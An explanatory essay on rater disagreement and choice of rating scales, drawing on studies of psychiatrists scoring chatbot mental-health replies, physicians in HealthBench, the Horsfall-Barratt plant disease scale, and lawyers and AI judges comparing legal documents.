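Even when a person or a computer can verify an AI's answer, for example by running a program or looking something up in a record, the reference answer can be wrong if people compiled it. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists independently answered each question from the patient's records, and a senior haematologist reviewed their disagreements. The AI system's answer differed from the resulting reference on 115 of 469 questions. The haematologist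 reviewed these and judged that the system was right and the reference wrong in 11 cases, and that both answers were defensible in another 39. Anyone who trusted the reference would have counted all 50 as errors by the AI.

A developer can also deliberately make a good answer worse, perhaps by deleting a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. Raters should then prefer the original. The developer knows which answer is better without relying on anyone's rating, but this method only covers flaws that somebody thought to introduce, and these may be easier to spot than the ones AI models produce on their own.

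Later outcomes are another possible reference. Plant pathologists can compare severity ratings with the harvest a few months afterwards. For advice about mental health, the equivalent would be whether the person sought treatment or recovered, which could take years to find out. Even then, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of one reply from the effects of everything else in the person's life.

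Often the only available reference is another expert's opinion, and the choice of expert can change the result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to judge which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, and their agreement was only slight to fair. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference.

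### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* makes the strongest case that experts disagree because they have different standards. Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering conditions from ADHD to psychosis, and collected a reply to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience then attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through the rating scales, practised on examples and discussed where they differed. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, scoring eight factors from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which reply.

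| Factor | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean | Single-rater ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
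| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Every ICC for a single rater was well below 0.40. Averaging the three raters' scores raised the ICC, but only to between 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations, support suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or go along with delusions. The average deviation among the three ratings was between 0.56 and 0.60 points for these replies, compared with a low of 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest where mistakes could be most dangerous, which is worrying if developers use such ratings to train safety systems. However, the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic, and the gap between suicide and ADHD was only 0.14 points, with a confidence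 interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

Raters agreed least on the "boundaries" factor, which covered how clearly a reply explained the AI's role and limits and advised professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2. In an interview afterwards, C said that a reply had to remind the user outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. Rater A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

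The interviews also revealed broader differences. A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold one would make people close the chat. C emphasised culture, because a reply that suits one community could be quite wrong for another.

Jafari and colleagues argue that these are coherent clinical views and that averaging erases them. For example, if A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which their rubric describes as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist saw the reply that way, just as no rater saw what the average described in the case of the dead and yellow tissue.

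They also doubt that more discussion would have helped. Experts who talk for long enough may converge because they want to agree, and their ratings would then no longer be independent. Discussion also works best when there is a right answer to find, and B said there is no independent test for a good response.

### How much of the disagreement was about standards?

The argument is convincing for boundaries, where C stated a rule and the scores fit it, but weaker for the other factors. Only one psychiatrist represented each clinical view, so the study can't separate a psychiatrist's philosophy from their rating habits. A gave higher scores than B on all eight factors, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which either a safety-first outlook or ordinary leniency could explain. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been justifying scores they had already given.

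Two of the statistics for boundaries are also less striking than they seem. Jafari and colleagues interpret the Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But alpha also becomes negative when raters simply use different parts of the scale. If one person gave every reply a 4, another a 3 and another a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though nobody had rated any reply above any other. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together. The paper also reports that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but this adds very little because C gave a 2 to 92% of all the replies.

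The harm scores are a bigger problem because the paper contradicts itself about what they mean. According to the main text, higher scores meant more potential harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so the text describes C as finding the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did. But in the appendix's rubric, a 1 for severity means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The description of the method also says that 1 is the worst score and 5 the best on every factor.

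If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C thought the replies were safer than A and B did. This reading is more likely, because otherwise all three considered the average reply quite dangerous, even A, who was generally satisfied with the replies. The ICCs are the same in either case, but the account of C's outlook changes. C may well have believed that the replies were nearly harmless but should have said they came from an AI. That position is reasonable, but it isn't the one the paper describes.

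The psychiatrists also saw few dangerous replies, since the average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8, near the top of the scale. The ICC falls when items differ little, so the low values for harm are poor evidence about whether psychiatrists can tell a dangerous reply from a safe one.

The wording of the boundaries factor probably contributed too. The rubric describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. Many replies may have fitted neither, because they recommended a professional and didn't diagnose anyone, but never mentioned being an AI. A rater who looked mainly at the disclaimer would give such a reply a 2, and one who looked mainly at the recommendation would give it a 4. A and C did have different standards, but the rubric also left each of them to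 decide whether the disclaimer or the recommendation mattered more.

Finally, each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that further calibration might have resolved some of the differences, but it might not have resolved many. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management reached a kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

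A much larger set of ratings gives some idea of how common personal standards are. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's medical answer met a particular criterion. The physicians were split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how strict they were overall accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgements and differences between the criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% explained by neither.

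The 2.4% may understate how much personal standards matter, because a physician with firm views on one subject would be strict only when that subject came up, and might be average overall. When the researchers allowed for each physician's strictness on each criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of the total variation, about half of what had been attributed to the criteria. Some of that 8% could be disagreement about boundaries, like that between A and C. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and because no physician judged the same case twice, the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from stable opinions and how much from a physician's mood at the time.

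### Sorting the disagreements

An AI project can learn more about why its experts disagree by making small changes and having them rate again. It should first give each rater some of the disputed items a second time, mixed with undisputed ones and with the earlier scores hidden. If raters often reverse their own judgements, much of the dispute is probably noise. This can happen even with specialists. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are hard to classify) and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

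Raters should repeat their ratings before they see anyone else's opinion. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a clinician graded the importance of 24 facts from consultations and disagreed with an AI grader on 15 of them. The clinician then reviewed those 15 with the AI's grade and reasoning visible, changed five grades and kept ten. The five look like slips, because the clinician's quick first pass had missed related details in the consultation. In one case, the patient had both a cough and signs in the calf, which together could point to a blood clot in the lung. But all five changes were towards the AI's grade, and the clinician may partly have been deferring to it. Regrading the facts without seeing the AI's response would have shown how many grades changed without prompting.

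*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) has the same weakness. Two of its authors re-judged disputed labels from a benchmark for detecting false statements by AI. Neither saw the other's decisions, but both saw the original labels and the reasons given by two AI models. They reviewed only items where the label and the two models did not all agree, so any mistake that all three shared stayed in the benchmark.

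If a disagreement persists after a blind repeat, the project can define the disputed boundary more exactly and supply any missing information. In the HealthBench ratings, physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, and 13% when it was clear. They also disagreed on only 13% when the medical question itself had no certain answer. This is encouraging because a project can add context but can't remove uncertainty from medicine. However, these differences explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context won't resolve every dispute.

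The project should also split any criterion that combines several questions. For boundaries, raters could separately record whether a reply says it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help when the person needs it, and whether it offers a diagnosis or treatment plan. A and C would probably agree on nearly all of these. They might still disagree about how many points a reply should lose for not saying it comes from an AI, but everyone could see that this was what they disagreed about.

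The best evidence that such changes help comes from VERA-MH, a test that the mental health company Spring Health developed to assess how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations with an early rubric and were inconsistent with one another. The developers then revised the rubric. In the next study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians received training, calibration and a form with 30 separately defined items. Three of the six rated each of 90 new conversations. All three agreed on 75% of the ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

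*VERA-MH* (2026) attributes part of this to narrower questions and to a fixed order in which some answers determine later ones. That is plausible, but the raters, training and conversations also changed, so the effect of the rubric alone is unknown. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so they may have been more alike in outlook than clinicians from different employers. The most common remaining disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

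A project that changes its rubric needs new, independent ratings. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians scored 100 passages of AI reasoning for stigma, then discussed every pair of scores more than one point apart and settled the ambiguous cases by consensus. The reported kappa of 0.75 covers only the 49 passages left after the researchers discarded the rest, including those with little or no stigma. It would have been more informative to have the same clinicians score new passages independently after the discussion.

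*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) had seven annotators rate AI responses, attend a workshop about their disagreements, and then rate independently again. The researchers compared both rounds with labels from three experts, so any improvement shows how far the annotators moved towards those experts.

Higher agreement after a rubric is revised doesn't by itself show that raters are applying the right standard. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI editor rewrote the parts of a rubric that had divided a panel of five AI judges. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human raters. The clearer wording had given the judges a common standard, but that standard was no closer to the one people were using. The same could happen with human experts if the person revising the rubric misunderstands what the experts care about.

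The last step is to ask the experts about specific items on which they still disagree. It helps to ask what the reply would have needed to get a higher score. C had a clear answer, but a rater who has none may not be applying a standard.

Disagreements also differ in how much they matter. Moll and colleagues had their senior haematologist sort the oncologists' disagreements by type. Of the 143 disagreements kept in the study, 39% were between answers that meant the same thing, another 36% made no difference clinically, and only 8% were clinically significant. One person made these judgments, but an independent oncologist also sorted a sample of the AI system's disagreements with the reference. Without seeing the haematologist's decisions, the oncologist mostly agreed with them about how serious those disagreements were.

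None of these projects carried out all the steps. A full test would take fairly little work for a set of ratings like the three psychiatrists', because it would need only the disputed replies and a few dozen others.

### Choosing a standard openly

Suppose A and C went through all of this and still disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. More ratings wouldn't help, since A and C would already agree about what each reply contained. Someone has to decide what the chatbot should do. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may prevent people from relying too much on AI but may also drive away those who have no other support.

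The VERA-MH rubric includes a decision on this. It rates a chatbot that fails to disclose or remind the user that it is an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Clinicians in the validation study had to apply that rule whether or not they accepted it, so their agreement with one another is partly evidence that they could follow Spring Health's standard. It does not show that clinicians in general share that standard. This is a sensible way to build a test, as long as the developers say who set the standard and why. Spring Health based its rubric on research, clinical guidelines and comments from outside clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. Developers who average A's and C's scores also set a standard, but they don't have to explain it.

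Some researchers would rather keep the disagreement than settle it. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts describe their approach before they start rating, and that developers store the scores by approach instead of combining them. They would also have a person review the most disputed kinds of reply. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends deciding for each criterion whether raters need to agree on a single label. On some criteria, such as whether a clinical note is complete enough, clinicians can differ for defensible reasons, and the disagreement is worth recording.

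It makes sense to decide criterion by criterion because agreement varies so much between criteria. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for whether a reply soothed the person but 0.40 for whether it endorsed what the person had said, although the 0.40 is very uncertain. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), clinicians rated AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. They differed by three or more points on a six-point scale in only about 2% of ratings. Differences that large never occurred for clarity, fluency or medical jargon, and were most common for prudence and the user's trust.

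Pooling the labels can also hide how hard some items are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagreed, the usual comparison with pooled labels often made AI judges look as good as people or better. With a fairer comparison, people did better than the AI judges overall on all three benchmarks.

Before keeping a disagreement, a developer needs some idea of what caused it. Two psychiatrists might score a reply differently because they disagree about disclosure or because one of them misread the reply. Only the first kind of disagreement could help someone design a chatbot, but both look the same in a table of scores. If the budget for repeat ratings and interviews is limited, AI models can help the developer choose which items to check. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts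 that several models had labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts the models had labelled differently.

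## Choosing the response scale

After a project decides what its raters should judge, it has to decide whether they will record a percentage, choose from a dozen classes, award points on a rubric or say which of two items is better. Plant pathologists relied for decades on a class scale that turned out to be slightly worse than asking for a percentage. For AI outputs, some of the best evidence comes from a study of lawyers, who did better when they compared two documents than when they scored each one on a rubric. Much of that advantage may have come from a preference for longer documents.

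### The Horsfall-Barratt scale

In the 1940s James Horsfall, a plant pathologist in Connecticut, was testing chemicals against leaf spot diseases and wanted a more exact measure than "low", "medium" or "severe". Horsfall and R. W. Barratt, a graduate student, divided the percentage scale into 12 classes: 0, 0–3, 3–6, 6–12, 12–25, 25–50, 50–75, 75–88, 88–94, 94–97, 97–100 and 100%. The classes are widest on either side of 50% and get narrower towards 0 and 100%. A rater picks a class for each leaf, and researchers usually replace the class with its midpoint, so every leaf in the 25–50% class counts as 37.5%.

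Horsfall (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that these widths were based on two ideas about eyesight. One was that "the human eye is a photocell that reads in logarithms". The other was that people look at the diseased tissue when less than half the leaf is diseased, and at the healthy tissue when more than half is.

The logarithms came from the Weber-Fechner law. Weber held that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting amount, so someone who can just tell 10% disease from 12% can just tell 40% from 48%. Fechner added that sensation grows with the logarithm of the amount, so each doubling feels like an equal step. If that were true of leaves, an increase from 25% to 50% disease would look as large as one from 3% to 6%, and there would be little point in asking anyone to distinguish 30% from 45%.

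Raters don't seem to see leaf disease in logarithms. If they did, their estimates would rise quickly at low severities and then level off. Chiang and Bock (2021), in *Understanding the ramifications of quantitative ordinal scales on accuracy of estimates*, report that all the evidence so far shows a linear relationship between estimated and actual severity. They also describe an experiment in which raters could distinguish severities between 25% and 50% more accurately than the Horsfall-Barratt classes allow. The experiment supported Weber's claim but not Fechner's. Raters make larger errors on leaves with more disease, but they can still tell 30% severity from 45%.

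The idea that raters switch from judging diseased tissue to judging healthy tissue at 50% severity has little more support. Bock and colleagues call it "apparently unproven" in their 2010 paper on the scale. T. T. Hebert published a critique of the scale's reasoning in 1982, when the scale was 37 years old. Bock, Del Ponte and Chiang (2024) report in *The Nuances of Plant Disease Severity Estimation Using Quantitative Ordinal Scales* that people still use it and similar scales.

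Horsfall's way of averaging ratings caused a further problem. His method was to average the class numbers of about a dozen plants and then convert the result to a percentage. If one leaf is in the second class (midpoint 1.5%) and another is in the sixth (midpoint 37.5%), the average class is the fourth, which has a midpoint of 9%, but the average of the two midpoints is 19.5%. Researchers now convert each rating to its class midpoint before averaging. They can also use a proportional odds model, which relies only on the order of the classes. Chiang and Bock report that it does better than midpoints when severity is 10% or less. People who average 1-to-5 scores for AI answers take a similar risk, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

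### Raters often choose the wrong class

A class scale might still be worthwhile if raters could use it more consistently than percentages, but in the pecan study by Bock and colleagues, raters chose the wrong class in 440 of 760 ratings. They had first estimated the diseased percentage of each fruit and later rated the same images on the Horsfall-Barratt scale. Between 25% and 75% severity, the scale has only two classes, each 25 points wide, and raters still chose the wrong class in 93 of 160 ratings.

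In that middle range, percentage estimates were at least as accurate as class ratings, and raters agreed more when they used percentages. Raters always used the classes second, so any benefit from practice should have favored the class ratings. Bock and colleagues add that classes had not saved time in earlier work on pecan scab, although speed is one of the usual reasons for choosing them.

Raters may also lose track of what the class numbers mean. Chiang and Bock describe a field test of a nine-class scale in which people rated as if all the classes were equally wide, which biased the averages. In the maize study, too, percentage ratings were more repeatable than ratings from 1 to 9.

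### How many extra leaves the classes cost

Errors on single leaves matter less if the averages still show which treatment worked. To find out how much the classes cost in a treatment trial, Bock and colleagues built a computer simulation from real estimates of citrus canker, which three raters had made on 200 leaves on two occasions. On average these estimates matched the actual severity. Their standard deviation, $\sigma$, followed a curve:

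$$\sigma = \frac{19.08\,x}{29.65 + x}$$

where $x$ is the actual severity in percent. The standard deviation is therefore about 4.8 points for a leaf with 10% disease and about 11 points for a leaf with 40%.

The simulated trials compared two treatments whose average severities usually differed by 10 percentage points, such as 40% and 50%. Individual leaves varied around each average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The program sampled leaves from each treatment, gave each leaf a severity estimate with a realistic random error, and tested whether the two averages differed. It also ran the same test on the estimates after converting them to Horsfall-Barratt midpoints. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often each method detected the difference, which measures its statistical power.

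Percentages had more power than classes, mainly when average severity was between 20% and 50%. In the worst cases, a researcher using classes needed 50% more leaves for the same chance of detecting the difference between treatments, for example 30 leaves instead of 20. Below 20% severity, where the classes are narrower, the two methods had about equal power. The difference in power was also small with 50 or more leaves per treatment. When the treatments had the same effect, both methods wrongly indicated a difference about 5% of the time, the rate the researchers had set.

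Accurate raters lost the most information by using a coarse scale. A rater whose estimates are usually within a few percentage points of the true value loses useful detail by reporting only "25–50%", while one who is often wrong by 20 points loses little. If this also holds for AI outputs, a project that pays for experts has more reason than most to avoid a coarse scale, provided the experts can make fine distinctions.

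The simulation probably made the classes look better than they are, because the simulated raters always chose the class that contained their own estimate, and the pecan study showed that real raters often don't.

Data from real wheat leaves also support this. In *Disease severity estimates*, the researchers converted four people's percentages to Horsfall-Barratt midpoints. The conversion lowered Lin's coefficient for most raters on most dates, by 0.003 to 0.468, but had little effect on bias. Chiang and Bock note, however, that every rater's estimates still distinguished the treatments after conversion, so a worse scale won't always change the conclusion.

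### Why 10-point classes do nearly as well

Percentages aren't always practical, and some raters dislike giving such exact figures. Chiang and Bock describe a 2014 simulation that used the same approach to look for a better class scale. It compared percentages, the Horsfall-Barratt scale, and scales with steps of 5 or 10 points, each with and without extra classes at low severity.

The best of the class scales, which Chiang and Bock call the amended 10% scale, had a class for no disease, six narrow classes up to 10% (0–0.1, 0.1–0.5, 0.5–1, 1–2, 2–5 and 5–10%) and 10-point classes above that. Chiang and Bock recommend that no class in the middle of the range be wider than 10 points.

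The curve for the citrus raters helps explain why this works. Replacing an estimate with the midpoint of its class adds error, with a standard deviation of about $w/\sqrt{12}$ if estimates fall evenly across a class $w$ points wide. The table compares this added error with the rater's own error, in percentage points.

| Actual severity | Rater's own error | Added by Horsfall-Barratt classes | Added by equal 10-point classes | Added by the amended 10% scale |
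|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 11.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Independent errors combine as squares, so a small error adds very little to a large one. At 40% severity, 10-point classes raise the total error only from 11.0 to 11.3 points, while the Horsfall-Barratt classes raise it to 13.1. The number of leaves a trial needs depends on the square of the total variation. Allowing for the simulated differences between leaves, a researcher would need about 6% more leaves with 10-point classes and 36% more with the Horsfall-Barratt scale. This approximation fits reasonably well with the simulated maximum of 50%.

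At 4% severity, a scale with equal 10-percentage-point classes adds more error than the rater does. It records a leaf with 1% disease and a leaf with 9% both as 5%. Finer steps at low severity avoid this, which matters because many trials compare treatments that both keep disease low.

The exact size of the steps is less important. Chiang and Bock cite one comparison in which 1-point steps were slightly more precise than 5-point steps, but the researchers recommended 5-point steps because they were simpler and quicker.

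All of this assumes unbiased raters. When Chiang and colleagues added over- and underestimation to the simulated ratings, they were surprised to find that a rater's bias reduced the test's power more than the choice of scale did. The amended 10% scale was still usually the best choice after percentages, while the Horsfall-Barratt scale and plain 10-point classes had the least power.

A uniform bias doesn't do this damage. A rater who adds 8 points to every leaf raises both treatment averages by 8 points, which doesn't change the difference between them. But a rater who overestimates lightly diseased leaves and underestimates heavily diseased ones makes the two treatments look more alike. Chiang and Bock point out that a perfectly uniform bias is hard to achieve in practice. A project with biased raters may therefore gain more by correcting their bias than by perfecting its scale.

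### Fifty-one lawyers and two ways to judge

No scan can measure the quality of a legal memo, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, produced documents that were meant to differ in quality. They used 30 tasks from a collection compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company, such as outlining a reply brief and finding the parts of a contract that a change of control would trigger. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. It wrote 50 versions at each level so that the results would not depend on a single draft.

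The raters were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. On some tasks, a lawyer received one document from each level and scored all three with a rubric. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for required content and deductions for faults such as invented facts. On other tasks, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs of documents and chose the better document in each pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

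| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per assessment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |

Guessing would put the higher-level document ahead 50% of the time, so the rubrics were only slightly better. (Tied rubric scores counted as half a success.) The methods differed by 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). The comparisons were also quicker, even though lawyers read three documents under either method.

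The rubrics did badly mainly because most criteria failed to separate the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of documents from different levels, one criterion at a time, both documents received the same points about three-quarters of the time. When the points differed, the higher-level document usually got more. Removing deductions hardly changed the lawyers' results, so deductions were not the problem.

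This may reflect these particular rubrics more than rubrics in general. A criterion that checks whether a memo mentions a deadline can't reward deeper analysis of the deadline, and depth was one of the things the researchers varied. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might have done better.

The intended order may also have been wrong for some pairs, so a lawyer who preferred the "good" document to the "excellent" one was not necessarily mistaken. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and thought the differences were realistic, but GPT-5.4 chose the "excellent" document over the "good" one only 69 times out of 100. The researchers had kept the differences subtle so that the comparisons would not be too easy.

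### Why the rank correlations exaggerate the gap

The rank correlations, which make comparisons look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless, are based on pooled judgements. For each task, the researchers combined all the lawyers' choices or scores, used them to rank the three quality levels, and compared that ranking with the intended one.

Pooling judgements magnifies a modest advantage in accuracy. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in each task. Suppose 17 lawyers judge a pair independently and the majority decides. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54.2% of the time, that falls to about 64%. The gap grows from 13 points for individual judgements to 29 points for the majority. The researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of taking a vote, but the effect is similar.

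The correlation also moves in large jumps because there are only three levels to rank. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels reduces it from 1 to 0.5.

For someone who relies on one lawyer's choice between two documents, the more relevant figure is the 66.9%, which means that about one choice in three went against the intended order. The rank correlation is more relevant to a benchmark that pools many people's judgements. But pooling doesn't remove a bias that most of the lawyers share, and they may share a preference for longer documents.

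### How much of the preference was for length?

In the lawyers' comparisons, the document meant to be better was the longer one 99.3% of the time. Always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 pairs. The "excellent" document stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,500, the new version had about 2,500. The lawyers chose the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs originally and in 43.7% after the lengths were reversed.

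The researchers split the original preference into a part associated with length, $L$, and a part associated with everything else, $Q$. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703$$

$$0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

The solution is $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. The lawyers' preference was 20.3 points above chance, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

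Yang and colleagues could not tell whether two-thirds of the preference reflected a bias towards length or a reasonable preference for fuller analysis, because they had nothing comparable to the measured leaf areas in the orchardgrass study. A longer legal document may be better because it covers more exceptions and explains its reasoning. Asking Claude for another thousand words may also have improved the weaker document, in which case the lawyers were right to change their minds.

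Bias is more plausible because there was no clear sign in the original comparisons that lawyers preferred the longer document more often when it was much longer. They may have responded to which document was longer without paying much attention to how much it added.

The same equations predict that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0% of the time if both documents were equally long. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, so most of the advantage of comparisons might disappear once length is equal. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the length test left out pairs of "good" and "intermediate" documents and included no rubric scoring. But they are a good reason not to treat the original 12.7-point gap as the benefit of switching to comparisons.

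### Why the plant and legal findings do not conflict

Plant pathologists do best with a number from 0 to 100, while the lawyers did better with no numbers at all. The percentage of a leaf that is diseased has a unit and a zero, so two raters who both write "20%" mean the same thing, even if one of them is wrong. The quality of a legal memo has no unit or zero, so a lawyer who gives it 70 out of 100 has to decide what 70 means, and a colleague may decide differently.

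Yang and colleagues compared pairwise choices with rubrics that sometimes had more than 20 criteria. They didn't ask for a mark out of 100, so their results can't show whether the lawyers would have done just as well by giving each document one overall score, which would be closer to estimating disease severity in plants.

Comparisons have a clear advantage when raters differ in generosity, because a constant bias cancels out, as it does for rater A in the five-leaf example. But a preference for long documents doesn't cancel out, and seeing two documents together might make the difference in length more noticeable.

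A comparison also records less information than a score does. If two replies to a suicidal person are both dangerous, a rater who has to choose will still pick one, and the choice won't show that neither was acceptable. Similarly, a grower who hears only that one field is more diseased than another can't tell whether either needs spraying. Rubrics have a different advantage, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, in that they show which criteria a document failed to meet.

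### AI judges and the numbers on the scale

Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI judges, and all matched the intended order more often with comparisons than with rubrics. AI judges often prefer longer answers too, so the doubts about length also apply to them. Unlike the lawyers, GPT-5.4 awarded more points to the better documents but took them away in deductions, and removing the deductions improved its rubric results substantially.

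Changing only the numbers an AI judge can choose from can change its score. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five language models score news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment, and online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, which differed in length and in whether they allowed decimals or included negative numbers. To compare the scores, they converted every scale to a range from 0 to 1.

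Changing one feature of the scale moved the average score by about 0.10, or a tenth of the full range. When the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high, about 20% of texts changed category.

Part of this is rounding error, much like the error that plant disease classes add. On a 3-point scale that uses whole numbers, the converted scores can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Rounding evenly spread scores to those values would move them by 0.125 on average. When the researchers switched between decimals and whole numbers on 3-point scales, the models' scores moved by 0.146, so rounding could explain most of the change. On 21-point scales, rounding would move scores by only about 0.013, but they moved by 0.078. The models were therefore doing more than rounding the same judgement, although some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

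Toxicity scores were the least stable. Depending on which feature changed, 29% to 40% of comments moved to a different category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. Negative numbers caused particular trouble. Toxicity can't fall below "not toxic", whereas a film review can be negative, neutral or positive. On a scale from −5 to +5, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even though it was the middle of the scale, and they put many more comments in the high category. Jo and colleagues recommend starting at 0 when the lowest score means that something is absent, which would also suit disease severity.

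People can make similar adjustments. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which survey respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although both scales had the same end labels.

Changing the scale had almost the same average effect on the models' scores with a detailed rubric as without one. This suggests that the instability came from turning a judgement into a number, which clearer criteria don't fix. The researchers ran the models with very little reasoning, and more reasoning made the three open models' scores slightly more stable.

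In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which scale brought AI judges' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students and six AI models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the average human score and the average AI score agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

This result doesn't show that coarser scales are better, because raters could use fractions on all three scales. A score of 3.65 out of 5 was as exact as 73 out of 100. The difference must have come from how people and models used the numbers, or from chance, since each benchmark had only 25 items. The best scale also varied between benchmarks. Agreement with the students doesn't show that the scores were accurate.

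Scores from different scales are not always interchangeable. When Li and colleagues converted one model's scores to a common range, the scores agreed well across scales for fairly objective tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They agreed much less for open-ended tasks, such as judging the quality of a summary. If one team scores summaries out of 5 and another scores them out of 100, multiplying the first team's scores by 20 won't make the two sets comparable.

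### Matching the scale to the purpose

The advice below about leaves comes from studies that measured disease severity and from many thousands of simulated trials. The advice about AI outputs is less certain, and the suggestion for safety decisions is an inference from what comparisons leave out.

| Purpose | Suggested scale | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how much of a leaf is diseased | Percentage, to the nearest point | Check raters for bias, which can do more damage than a poor scale |
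| Compare treatments when percentages are impractical | 10-point classes with finer steps below 10% | Average the midpoints and not the class numbers, or use a method for ordered classes |
| Decide which of two AI outputs is better | Pairwise comparison | Include pairs in which the better output is shorter |
| Find out what is wrong with an AI output | Rubric, with a separate record for each criterion | Check that the criteria separate good outputs from mediocre ones |
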